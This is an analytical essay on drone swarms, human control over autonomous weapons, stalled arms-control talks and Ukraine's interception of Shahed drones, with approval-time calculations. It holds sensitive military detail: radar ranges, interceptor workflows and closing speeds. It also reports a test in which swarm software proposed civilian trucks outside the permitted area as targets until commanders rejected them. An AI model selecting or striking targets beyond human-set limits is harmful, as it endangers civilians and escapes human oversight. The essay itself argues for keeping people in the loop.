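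Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but its supporters weakened it step by step to win over Russia and the United States. By Friday night the "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

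The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric argued for human control before the UN Security Council (ICRC, 2026).

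### Why some states oppose a treaty

The United States and Russia say that existing law is enough. JURIST reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms, while Russia argues that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against defence needs. Türkiye accepts a framework that records what states agree on but does not want it to lead to a treaty.

The ICRC's own analysis gives this position some support. The ICRC derives nearly all its proposed limits from existing rules and says a rigorous legal review should already lead armies to adopt many of them. If so, a treaty might add little for armies that review their weapons carefully, and it might not restrain the others. But states disagree about what the existing rules require, and a treaty could settle such disagreements. For example, one state could read the rules as forbidding a swarm that nobody can recall, while another could approve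 the same swarm after its own review.

Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines after most states judged the CCW's restrictions too weak. No single state could then block the text, but states that refused to join would not be bound by it. The ICRC credits the mine ban with a vast decrease in victims but acknowledges that mines remain in use partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do.

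## The view that speed matters less than claimed

Sceptics doubt that waiting for a human decision loses wars. States that believe it does will be slow to accept a treaty on human control. In the October War of 1973, Israel used drones to trick Egyptian air defences into switching on their radars and firing at the wrong targets. Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that the Egyptians wasted ammunition and, more importantly, helped Israel to find their positions. Faster reactions by the Egyptian crews would only have revealed those positions sooner.

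### Boyd's "orient" step

The Egyptian crews observed the drones and acted promptly, but they misunderstood what they saw. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that armies hoping to win by automating John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle neglect orientation, the step where such mistakes occur.

The popular version of the OODA loop has four equally important steps, so a computer that shortens any of them makes the whole cycle faster. Boyd's fuller version, from a 1995 briefing, centres on orientation, the understanding of the world that people bring to a fight. Their culture, experience and ways of analysing new information form that understanding. Boyd wrote that orientation shapes "the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act".

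Faster computers would have helped the Egyptians detect the drones and calculate their paths but, on Johnson's account, would not have led them to suspect that somebody wanted them to shoot. Nor does computation determine which interests are worth soldiers' lives, or when a government should seek peace instead of escalating.

Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, similarly reads Boyd as saying that real advantage comes from disrupting the enemy's orientation rather than from speed alone. But Boyd, who had flown fighters in Korea, also observed that pilots who went through the loop faster gained a decisive edge. A fight between two swarms is air-to-air combat, where, Johnson notes, even critics who find the loop useless for nuclear crises or insurgencies grant it some value.

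Johnson makes two claims, and better AI weakens the first much more than the second. The first is that machines interpret unfamiliar situations badly because they learn from past data and lack human intuition. He wrote this in 2022 about "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and he accepts that a machine with general intelligence could complete the whole loop. The second is that people must decide what a war is for. A very capable machine could propose an aim, but its speed would not be a reason to adopt it.

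### Cheap predictions and valuable judgement

Avi Goldfarb studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer, studies military technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what an object is or where it will go. Judgement means deciding how much each possible result matters. They argue that human judgement becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier, just as people want more butter when bread becomes cheaper.

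In a swarm battle, software can predict an opposing drone's flight path because radar supplies a stream of positions, physics limits how the drone can move, and the drone's next positions soon show whether the prediction was right. Deciding whether the battle is worth fighting requires judgement. Sensor data cannot determine, for example, whether to fire 25 interceptors to defend one base when another may need them tomorrow.

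The decision to shoot at an object depends on the probability *p* that it is hostile, which software can estimate more accurately with a better camera, and on the harms at stake, which somebody still has to weigh. Suppose shooting down a hostile drone prevents harm *H*, and shooting down a harmless aircraft causes harm *C*. Leaving aside the price of the interceptor, shooting makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/(*H* + *C*). If a commander considers a wrongful shot 19 times as bad as letting a hostile drone through, the software should attack only when it is more than 95 per cent sure. If the commander considers the two equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent.

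Once somebody has chosen a threshold, software can apply it thousands of times. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this, writing that judgement can lead to automation where people can specify it in advance. The table sets out their view of where automation works, with examples from a swarm battle added.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement people can define in advance** | Machines do well: intercepting a familiar type of drone over a closed area | Automation is risky: identifying a new model that resembles a civilian drone |
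| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: choosing which of several bases to reinforce | People do better: deciding whether to fight at all |

Johnson disagrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay about the loop. Goldfarb and Lindsay assign prediction to the "orient" step and judgement to the "decide" step, so in their view AI is already taking over part of orientation, the step Johnson most wants people to keep. They differ partly over words, because Boyd's orientation includes both recognising things and valuing them, but the difference has practical consequences. An army that followed Goldfarb and Lindsay could let software assemble the commander's picture of the battle. Johnson would worry that the software's selection of what to show had already settled much of the decision.

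The economic argument also has a gap. Making predictions easier to produce increases the demand for judgement, but it doesn't give an officer more time to exercise it. Hill and Gerras's overloaded officer, who approves attacks in groups of ten, is short of that time. Goldfarb and Lindsay foresee some of the difficulty, and expect armies to need better-educated junior personnel who can tell when a prediction rests on poor data.

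They also expect enemies to adapt. If AI becomes good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem", for example by corrupting the data or presenting targets that are morally harder to attack. Wars might then become longer and less decisive, even if each attack took less time. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) likewise predict uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy.

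### Swarms in name only

Some researchers question how much drone swarms, which are said to outpace people, actually decide for themselves. Kallenborn complained in 2021 that news outlets often use "drone swarm" to mean many drones at once. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov calls "swarm" one of the most overused words in the war in Ukraine.

Veselov's test is close to Kallenborn's, and Veselov would call a hundred drones on preset routes a salvo. He adds a middle case, in which drones follow a synchronised plan without communicating. This may look like a swarm from the ground, but people planned the coordination before take-off. Ukraine prepared for 18 months before attacking Russian bomber bases with 117 drones in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, and Veselov credits the success to the plan.

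Robert Tollast, of the London defence institute RUSI, describes most current technology as one operator controlling several machines. He writes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. According to the summary of Fink and Westlake's article, Ukraine "already uses drone swarm systems". The two statements give very different impressions of the war, but they could both be true if Ukraine uses only a few such systems or if the article defines "swarm" more loosely.

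Some sellers define "swarm" strictly. Serhii Kupriienko of the software company Swarmer requires every drone to know everything about the others and to decide without a leader, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. A strict definition can also be good marketing for a seller whose product meets it. Press accounts are often less careful. The Bloomberg article retold by InternetUA described the demonstration in Maryland, in which an operator chose all five aim points on a tank, and concluded that autonomous swarms had become a reality.

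Even Kallenborn's use of the term "swarm" is open to question. He called Israel's use of drones against Hamas in May 2021 "a true drone swarm" whose members made collective decisions, but conceded in the same article that little was known about the event. He does take the technology seriously, and warns in *Swarming Drones* that the spread of swarms could be destabilising if they prove decisive.

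Calling drones on fixed routes a "swarm" exaggerates how far machines already make collective decisions in combat, because such drones make very few. Defenders may still have little time, since even uncoordinated drones can overwhelm a crew if enough arrive together. Tollast also warns against waiting for fully autonomous swarms while overlooking what one operator can already do with many drones.

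### The test of a fast campaign

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 gave both sides of the argument new material. The Washington Post reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly because of AI. Project Maven's software identified possible targets, and Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, helped planners sort information and set priorities. Husain, co-author of *Hyperwar*, told Fortune (2026) that AI was speeding up the American military's decision-making.

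By contrast, Lindsay argued in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026) in March that "commanders still command" and that AI was making people more important in war. He attributed the campaign's speed to decades of organisational experience and to the many people who keep the systems running. He also thought Israel's lax rules of engagement probably contributed more to civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly.

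Lindsay's conclusion has hardly changed since 2020, although AI has advanced. That year he and Goldfarb described recent progress in AI as better prediction. By 2026 a general-purpose model was helping to rank targets, which depends partly on what commanders value. Lindsay can reply that the planners supplied those values, since in his view AI systems have none of their own. But if sceptics call each task prediction once a machine can do it, no advance in AI could count against them. Evidence of how often planners changed the model's rankings would be a fairer test.

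Arquilla, a defence analyst, argues more bluntly in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that the bombing was fast and still failed to make Iran submit. He places it in a long line of failures that includes Vietnam, where the United States dropped more bombs on the North than fell on Nazi Germany. This history makes Iran weaker evidence about speed, because if bombing rarely wins wars by itself, a slower campaign would probably have failed too. Quick decisions were not enough for victory, but the war does not show that slower ones would have worked as well.

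Arquilla is more persuasive about the harm haste can do. Before the strike on the girls' school, he writes, nobody took the time to check the old data against recent satellite images. His calculation that 500 targets a day left just under three minutes for each is weaker evidence than it looks, because it assumes officers handled them one at a time. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost an hour per target.

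Reports also disagree about how fast the campaign became. The goal was 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* suggests that the American commander, Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces had reached it. In the quoted remarks, Cooper said that processes that once took hours or days now took seconds, which describes how long a step takes, not how many targets a headquarters handles. Arquilla says the goal remained a distant dream.

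Arquilla, one of the harshest critics of speed in a campaign, nevertheless accepts that speed is valuable in a fight. He calls Ukraine's use of AI to guide drones "truly a quantum leap in tactical operations" and expects swarms to attack from all directions with a speed and accuracy that no group of human operators could match.

### Where tactics end

The distinction between campaigns and single engagements is sensible. In a campaign lasting weeks, commanders have time to reconsider and the enemy has time to adapt, so choosing the wrong objective can do far more harm than deciding slowly. An interceptor closing on a drone may have only seconds, in which case any human judgment of the situation must already be in its orders.

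Lindsay's own work suggests that fights between drone swarms suit machines. His *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the uncertainty of conflict makes ambitious automation difficult, and that armies are more likely to use AI in well-ordered settings. A small area of airspace that is closed to friendly pilots and watched by radar is among the most orderly settings in combat.

How long a decision takes does not settle who should make it, though. Software can decide in an instant which interceptor takes which target, and the choice matters little. It can decide just as quickly to follow attackers retreating across a border, but that could widen the war. A commander can foresee this and forbid it. The hard case is again one that nobody foresaw, like the stray medical helicopter. Lindsay recalls that an American cruiser mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a single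 engagement with consequences far beyond the ship.

Shooting down one more attack drone over one's own base will usually change nothing beyond the base, so Johnson's claim that tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects" is too strong. But a commander can't know beforehand which interception will have wider effects. Setting the software's threshold for firing therefore means deciding how much protection to give up by having it hold fire when in doubt.

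White (2026), an official at the US Army War College, proposes that commanders vary how much confidence they require, demanding near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accepting less when defending against a fast attack. Somebody must then recognise which situation the army is in, and that is again a matter of orientation.

### Whether fast tactics hurry higher decisions

White's larger claim is that the OODA loop is collapsing into "predict-act". In this model, software acts on a prediction as soon as its confidence passes a set level, and the human's decision is to set that level beforehand. His clearest examples are tactical: air defences such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, and drones with terminal guidance. At higher levels of command, software forecasts where an enemy will dig in and proposes plans with confidence scores. White believes commanders are moving from choosing among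 such plans to authorising them in advance, but he names no headquarters where software puts a plan into effect by itself.

Automation could still spread to higher levels of command without anyone intending it. If a swarm uses up 25 interceptors in ten minutes, the commander must decide sooner whether to commit the next 25, and may rely on the swarm's own software to judge how the fight is going. Like Hill and Gerras, Johnson expects officers under pressure to alter software without permission. He also expects generals with live data to interfere in small decisions. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become normal across a defence organisation, they may increase speed but reduce human consideration.

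In a passage Johnson quotes, Boyd wrote that the faster rhythm of an army's lower levels must work within the slower rhythm of the higher ones. For example, interceptors can finish a fight in ten minutes under a plan that headquarters reviews once a day. The technology allows this, but commanders have to resist their own wish for speed to maintain it. Some targets do require speed, since a mobile missile launcher may be gone within minutes, but a building will still be there after someone has checked a new photograph.

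## Whether swarms fight each other in war today, and who decides

No publicly documented battle has yet pitted two coordinating swarms against each other. Drones destroy other drones over Ukraine every day, but usually a crew sends one interceptor after one attacker, and a person decides whether to attack. Armed forces may have gone further in secret.

### From radar track to impact

Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies to its target and explodes there. The Shahed-131 and 136 have propellers, while the newer Shahed-238 has a jet engine. Russia launches them together with Parodiya decoys, which imitate attack drones.

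A Ukrainian interception starts with radar. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes a Swedish aircraft, the Saab 340, whose radar, at a height of 6,000 metres, can track other aircraft 300 to 400 kilometres away. Ground radars have a shorter range, partly because the curve of the Earth hides low-flying drones. Ukraine's Giraffe radars reach up to 100 kilometres and its RADA systems usually 10 to 35. Radar coverage of the country is still very incomplete, so Ukraine also uses other sensors.

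By the time a radar picks up a Shahed, the interceptor crew should already be in position. An experienced crew needs 10 to 30 minutes to set up, according to *Як дрони-перехоплювачі полюють на "Шахеди"* (Shyrokun, 2026), an account by the news agency RBC-Ukraine. The crew tells a duty officer when it is ready, then waits for news of a target and an order to launch. A drone operator usually works with a navigator and several specialists who run the group's own radar. The radar supplies the target's coordinates, and the group works out a path to the target.

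After take-off, the crew knows roughly where the target is, how high and fast it is flying, and in which direction. They still have to find it with the interceptor's camera and get the interceptor into position to hit it, which is the hardest part. Close to the target, the interceptor's software recognises the Shahed. The operator presses a button to lock on, and the interceptor flies the rest of the way by itself.

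| Step | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Detect | Radars and other sensors, with specialists running them |
| Identify | The crew, from radar data and the camera; software recognises the Shahed at close range |
| Choose | Commanders pass a target to the crew, who find it in the air |
| Approve | The crew receives an order to launch; the operator later presses the lock-on button |
| Attack | The operator flies most of the way; terminal guidance finishes the attack |
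| Assess | The crew records the hit on video, and officials verify it |

People therefore approve the attack twice, first when they order the launch and again when the operator presses the button. Whoever orders the launch may have little more than a radar track to go on, but the operator can look at the target. The second approval is therefore the better protection for a friendly aircraft mistaken for a Shahed. If designers removed the button, a person would still approve the attack, but earlier and with less information.

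Terminal guidance software now steers the interceptor through the last part of the flight, when there is least room for error. TAF Industries, which makes the Octopus-100 interceptor under licence from Ukraine's defence ministry, told RBC-Ukraine that the software can hit the target despite bad weather, jamming or an operator's error. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim about jamming is plausible because an interceptor that steers by its own camera no longer depends on its radio link. It can also keep attacking without that link, so an operator who loses the link after locking on may be unable to call off the attack.

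### An interceptor that is 95 per cent automatic

In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a system that automates 95 per cent of an interception, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. It had passed a combat trial in the Kharkiv region. Rozhyk (2026) explains in *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* that the operator watches the targets move in real time, picks one and orders the strike. Software then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the Shahed and homes in on it.

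TechRadar's headline about the same system was more dramatic, *Ukraine's interceptor identifies and strikes Shaheds with no human control* (Udinmwen, 2026), but the article's summary put human control at 5 per cent. Neither percentage shows who decides. Picking a target and ordering a strike may take a few seconds of a flight that lasts several minutes, so software could do 99 per cent of the work with a person still in the loop.

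The more important difference is when the human decides to strike. An ordinary crew locks on after the camera has found the target, but the operator in Kharkiv orders the strike before the interceptor has recognised anything, so the software makes the final identification. Unless the operator also watches the camera and can call off the attack, the system lacks the human check that locking on provides.

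Cheap interceptors are also becoming more automated. In November Zoria (2026), in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone*, reported that an upgraded interceptor called Zirka had brought down a jet-powered Shahed. Its vision software detects the target, tracks it and guides the interceptor in, while the crew mostly manages the closing speed. A small computer now does much of what once required a skilled pilot, which makes it easier to train crews or do without them.

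### The air war in numbers

Ukrainian forces hit 408,000 Russian drones between January and late October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). Crews record every hit on video in DELTA, the army's command system. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, verifies the hits. Nearly 248,000 of the drones were fixed-wing aircraft and nearly 125,000 had several rotors. Only about 35,000 were Shahed types, so most of this fighting involves small drones rather than long-range attacks.

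Interceptor drones were one of several weapons behind these numbers. They became common in 2026 partly because of their cost. UNITED24 Media compares a $5 million Patriot missile with a $100,000 Shahed. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more combat sorties in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week in May.

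Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives October totals of 6,473 Shaheds launched and 4,859 destroyed. The interception rates for jet and non-jet drones imply that about 4,000 of those launched were jets, and that jets made up more than four-fifths of the roughly 1,600 that Ukraine did not destroy.

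| Period | Propeller-driven drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | – | – | 80% |
| March 2026 | – | – | 90% |
| October 2026 | 89% | 66% | 75% |
| November 22–28, 2026 | 91% | 77% | 83% |
| Early December 2026 | – | 80% | – |

*As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) gives the rates for December 2025 and March. The late November rates come from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) and *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (h.ua, 2026), which counts 871 of 1,126 jet drones shot down. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the November total includes decoys and drones that Ukraine jammed, while the October total covers only Shaheds. All the figures are Ukraine's own. They cover every means of defence,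 including fighter aircraft, missiles, guns and jamming, so they do not show how well interceptor drones perform by themselves.

The latest rate, 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones shot down, is a claim by the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi. He called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

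Believers in hyperwar could take the autumn decline as evidence that people are too slow. The jets fly at around 400 kilometres an hour, which leaves less time to detect and intercept them, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that gun crews' time to react can shrink from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

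But an interceptor slower than a jet cannot catch it from behind, however quickly someone approves the attack. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi blame Ukrainian leaders for failing to foresee the jets, and say that manufacturers must now refine new interceptors and mass-produce them. Their account is closer to the sceptics' view that a side loses ground because it has misread the enemy. The interception rate for jets has risen since October, after faster interceptors began moving towards mass production. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

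The workload of Ukraine's crews also seems different from that of Hill and Gerras's overloaded officer. In the last week of November, Russia launched an average of 273 drones a day, or about one every five minutes across the whole country. The drones come in waves, so the peaks are much worse than the average, but Ukraine has kept people in the loop partly by dividing the work among a great many crews, each of which can concentrate on one target.

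### Whether the attackers are swarms

Targets can be hard to intercept without being swarms. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) describes Russia changing routes and altitudes throughout October and combining attack drones with decoys and missiles. People can plan all of this before launch, and Veselov would call drones on such preset routes a salvo.

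Radio links between drones do not by themselves show that the drones are acting as a swarm, because one drone can relay another's video to an operator without the two dividing up any tasks.

Russia also owes some of its success to organisation. Major General Steven Marks told the US Senate (*On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026) that the Russian unit Rubicon buys its equipment centrally, trains its own operators and develops new tactics. It hunts artillery and supply hubs behind the front. Marks had reason to stress the threat because he was asking senators to support a similar effort, but the advantage he described came from skilled people with a clear task, not from drones that make collective decisions.

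Defenders could also coordinate without a swarm. The Ukrainian ministry reports that the current defence minister, Evgeniy Khmara, has discussed linking different surface-to-air missile systems in one tactical network. Software in such a network could assign targets to interceptor crews, as the central computer does in the example of five drones and five targets, but people would still fly the interceptors.

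### One operator with several drones

Swarmer, Auterion and Helsing are known for software that can let one person control several drones. Fink and Westlake describe Auterion's Nemyx and Helsing's Altra as comparable to Swarmer's system, but their figure of more than 100,000 combat missions applies only to Swarmer.

That figure is large for one company, but it averages only about 3,400 missions a month from April 2024 to September 2026. The Ukrainian defence ministry says soldiers recorded 1.8 million results of completed missions in one module of DELTA in September 2026 alone. The two counts may define a mission differently, and use of Swarmer's software has probably grown, but the software seems to play a part in well under one per cent of Ukraine's drone missions. The figure also covers every mission the software "supported", but several drones may not have divided up tasks on each one.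 Swarmer's claim is therefore compatible with Tollast's statement that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says drones with the company's technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, according to a Bloomberg article retold by InternetUA. In hundreds of these, software also helped identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment on the numbers. The drones flew individually, so the strikes are evidence of autonomy in combat but not of swarming.

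Meier said that a human commander always checks a target the software has found before letting the drone strike, although the technology could already work without this check. Meier described whether to remove it as a "political decision" that the company would stay out of. If Meier is right, Ukraine keeps the check by choice and could quickly drop it. Campaigners for a treaty can reasonably find this more worrying than if the technology still needed a human check.

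Auterion promises that operators using Nemyx, its software for groups of drones, keep "positive control" while the drones coordinate in real time. Helsing's Altra is harder to assess because Fink and Westlake give no mission count for it.

### Camp Blanding

Accounts of the live-fire test in Florida in January 2026 differ on how many drones took part. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes a Pentagon video in which troops launch four drones on January 8 and one leads the other three towards a column of inflatable tanks. A defence official said one operator commanded "three different types" of drone. Auterion (2026), whose software the drones appear to have used, reports three strike drones and three targets.

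The accounts are consistent if the leader was a fourth drone that carried no explosives. DefenseScoop reports that only some of the drones were armed.

The official did not say whether or how the drones used AI. If three drones only followed a leader, Bates and Quick would not call them a swarm. But hitting separate targets at nearly the same time is useful in war and requires little collective decision-making.

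### The trucks that people refused to attack

Swarm Forge, the Pentagon programme behind the Florida test, holds its Crucibles about every three months. DefenseScoop reports that the programme is seeking complete "swarm packages" of drones, software and tactics that can go to military units within 90 days. The drones in a package must come from several manufacturers and have no central point of failure. Operators should also be able to change the confidence level the software must reach before it classifies a target, even during a mission. White similarly proposes that commanders vary this threshold with the situation.

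InternetUA's account of the June Crucible contains some of the best public evidence on the value of human approval. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups outside the area of operations, but military commanders rejected the proposals. A Pentagon official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

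In combat, a swarm without an approval step might have attacked those trucks. They were outside the boundary fixed before launch, which should have protected them, but the software proposed them as targets anyway. Designers could program the software never to propose a target outside the boundary. A civilian truck inside it would still depend on correct identification or a person's refusal to approve the attack.

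The official called the human role "on the loop" because the drones could find and attack a target by themselves while a commander confirmed the choice. But if the drones need that confirmation, the commander is "in the loop". If officials use the terms this loosely, two of them could describe the same system in opposite ways, and a count of systems with people "on the loop" would mean little.

No company had yet managed everything the Pentagon wanted, so the Pentagon planned to combine several companies' products. Radio links, computing power aboard the drones and target recognition in unfamiliar places remained difficult. A third Crucible, due in September, was to include launching several drones from a single launcher. Auterion has flown two swarms of 11 drones each at the same time.

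### The Pentagon's drone group and a prize for orders

Marks directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up to coordinate its work on autonomous weapons. The group's operators and engineers work together and test equipment to find its limits. Marks told the Senate in March that the group had already sped up development, but gave no example of a system in combat. The written statement contains no budget figure and mentions only "reconciliation funding", money that Congress approved through a special budget procedure.

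The Pentagon has also offered a prize for software that turns spoken orders into swarm actions. Robotics Press' *Drone Swarm Technology*, an investment analysis and not a strong source, puts the prize at $100 million and expected results in the third quarter of 2026. In November, Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was developing software that would let one operator control a mixed group of uncrewed machines. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the development of such software does not show that swarms are being used in combat.

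Such software would change the human role even if a person still gave every order, because an order in words leaves much more to interpretation than a target marked on a screen. If a commander says "search the wood and stop anything that comes out", the software has to determine what "stop" and "anything" mean.

### Tests in Britain, Sweden and China

In the trial by Britain, the United States and Australia on Salisbury Plain, soldiers assigned areas to search and launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), the drones divided the area among themselves, scanned it and sent back images. Repeated rounds of identification and confirmation made the software better at spotting targets in woodland. The drones searched for targets but did not attack them.

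The defence publisher Janes photographed an eight-drone swarm test in Britain in April, with pilots standing by. In an operation, AI would control the swarm and people would decide whether to use lethal force. This arrangement would be easy to keep while the swarm searches for vehicles, but harder in a fight with another swarm, where each interception is a use of force.

A Swedish test went further in removing the person from the choice of target. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that a drone had selected and bombed a target by itself, using a map that a person had drawn. Drawing the map is the simplest form of deciding before the fight. A test with one drone cannot establish whether the same limits would hold for a group, or against an enemy who knew where the lines on the map were.

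The largest advertised systems are Chinese. The 96-drone and 200-drone systems described earlier have appeared publicly only in tests and demonstrations. These are reasonable evidence that China can launch many drones quickly, but they give little indication of how the drones would perform against jamming or another swarm.

### What would show that swarm combat has begun

Video of many drones colliding in the air would not be enough to show that swarms are fighting each other, because people may have assigned every target. Suppose ten interceptors meet ten attackers, and each interceptor independently picks a target at random. On average, 10 × 0.9^10, or about 3.5, of the attackers would have no pursuer. If every attacker has exactly one pursuer, then either a swarm or a person has coordinated the defence. That person could be an officer with a radar screen who gave each crew a different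 target.

The way drones respond when a plan breaks down would be better evidence of coordination. If an interceptor fails and another takes over its target without an order from the ground, the interceptors are coordinating. The same is true of attacking drones if they lose one and, without an order, the survivors divide up its task or change formation to get around the defence. Investigators would need software logs, recordings of the radio traffic or intact wreckage to rule out a human order or a plan made before take-off. DELTA's video archive could help find likely cases, but video alone cannot show who gave the instructions.

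For a fight to count as swarm-versus-swarm, both groups would have to pass this test and be trying to disable each other. If a coordinating group of interceptors fought a salvo of Shaheds, only the interceptors would pass. Swarms will probably first appear in air defence in this form, since only one side needs to master the technology, and it is close to what Lockheed Martin demonstrated at T-REX.

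In the combat systems in the table, a person picks or confirms the target. The drone with the least human direction flew in a test.

| System | Drones | What the human does | What the machine does | Combat or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor with terminal guidance | One | Flies to the target and locks on | Flies the last stretch | Combat |
| Kharkiv interceptor system | One for each order | Picks a target and orders the strike | Flies there, recognises the Shahed and hits it | Combat trial |
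| Swarmer | Several | Confirms the target and decides to engage | Works out which drone is best placed; divides tasks | Combat |
| Auterion in Ukraine | One | Checks the target | Sometimes finds the target; carries out the strike | Combat |
| Camp Blanding | Three or four | Commands the group | Leader guides the others; role of AI undisclosed | Test |
| Swarm Forge, June | At least four | Accepts or rejects targets | Searches and proposes targets | Test |
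| T-REX | Undisclosed | Switches on terminal guidance | Launches the drones, forms a wall and locks on | Test |
| Salisbury Plain | Up to six | Assigns areas and missions | Divides the area, scans it and sends images | Test |
| British swarm, April | Eight | Would decide on lethal force | Controls the swarm | Test |
| Swedish drone | One | Draws the map | Picks a target and strikes it | Test |
| China's Atlas | 96 | One technician controls the group | Picks out a command vehicle among similar targets and strikes it | Demonstration |

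## How much time a drone fight leaves for a human decision

In the publicly known combat systems, a person still picks or confirms each target. Whether people can keep doing so depends partly on how many seconds they get. The time available is the distance at which a defender detects an attacker, divided by the speed at which the two approach each other:

available time = detection distance ÷ closing speed

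Two drones flying head-on close at the sum of their speeds, while a drone flying straight at a gun crew on the ground closes only at its own speed.

### Twenty-five opponents in a 500-metre cube

In the academies' 2017 tournament, two aircraft flying head-on at the Zephyr II's cruising speed, and so closing at 36 metres a second, would have crossed the 500 metres of the arena between them in about 14 seconds. If a supervisor needed five seconds to look at each enemy aircraft and approve an attack on it, they could approve only two attacks before the swarms met. Approving attacks on 25 opponents would take 125 seconds.

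Now suppose that the same aircraft detect each other at ten kilometres. They meet after about 278 seconds, so the supervisor can approve all 25 attacks with two and a half minutes to spare. The longer sensor range has the same effect as making the supervisor react twenty times faster.

The five seconds are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Twenty-five approvals fit into 278 seconds only if each takes 11 seconds or less. One of the Israeli officers Hill and Gerras quote spent 20 seconds on each target, and at that rate 25 approvals would take more than eight minutes. In the cube, the supervisor would have had about half a second per target, and people need roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on.

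The real matches continued after the swarms first met. DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Live-Fly Competition Begins* (2017) describes each match as two 30-minute rounds. If all three matches ran their full length, the 80 tags averaged one every two and a quarter minutes. The aircraft must have begun many chases that ended without a tag, but one person could perhaps have approved which enemy each aircraft went after. Approving each shot would have been much harder. If the simulated weapon had a range of 50 metres, two aircraft meeting head-on would have covered that distance in 1.4 seconds.

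### Jet-powered drones

Russia's attack drones fly much faster than foam models. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) gives top speeds of about 185 kilometres an hour for the propeller-driven Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed-136, 500 for the jet-powered Geran-4 and 600 for the jet-powered Geran-5. A Ukrainian lawmaker expects that the newest jet-powered drone may reach 1,000, according to Mukhina's *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* (2026).

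The table shows how long each would take to reach a defender who detected it at various distances. Four and 12 miles are the ranges of two kinds of radar at American bases in the Middle East, and 100 kilometres is the longest range of Ukraine's Giraffe radars.

| Drone | 1 km | 4 miles (6.4 km) | 12 miles (19.3 km) | 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2, 185 km/h | 19 s | 2 min 5 s | 6 min 16 s | 32 min |
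| Geran-4, 500 km/h | 7 s | 46 s | 2 min 19 s | 12 min |
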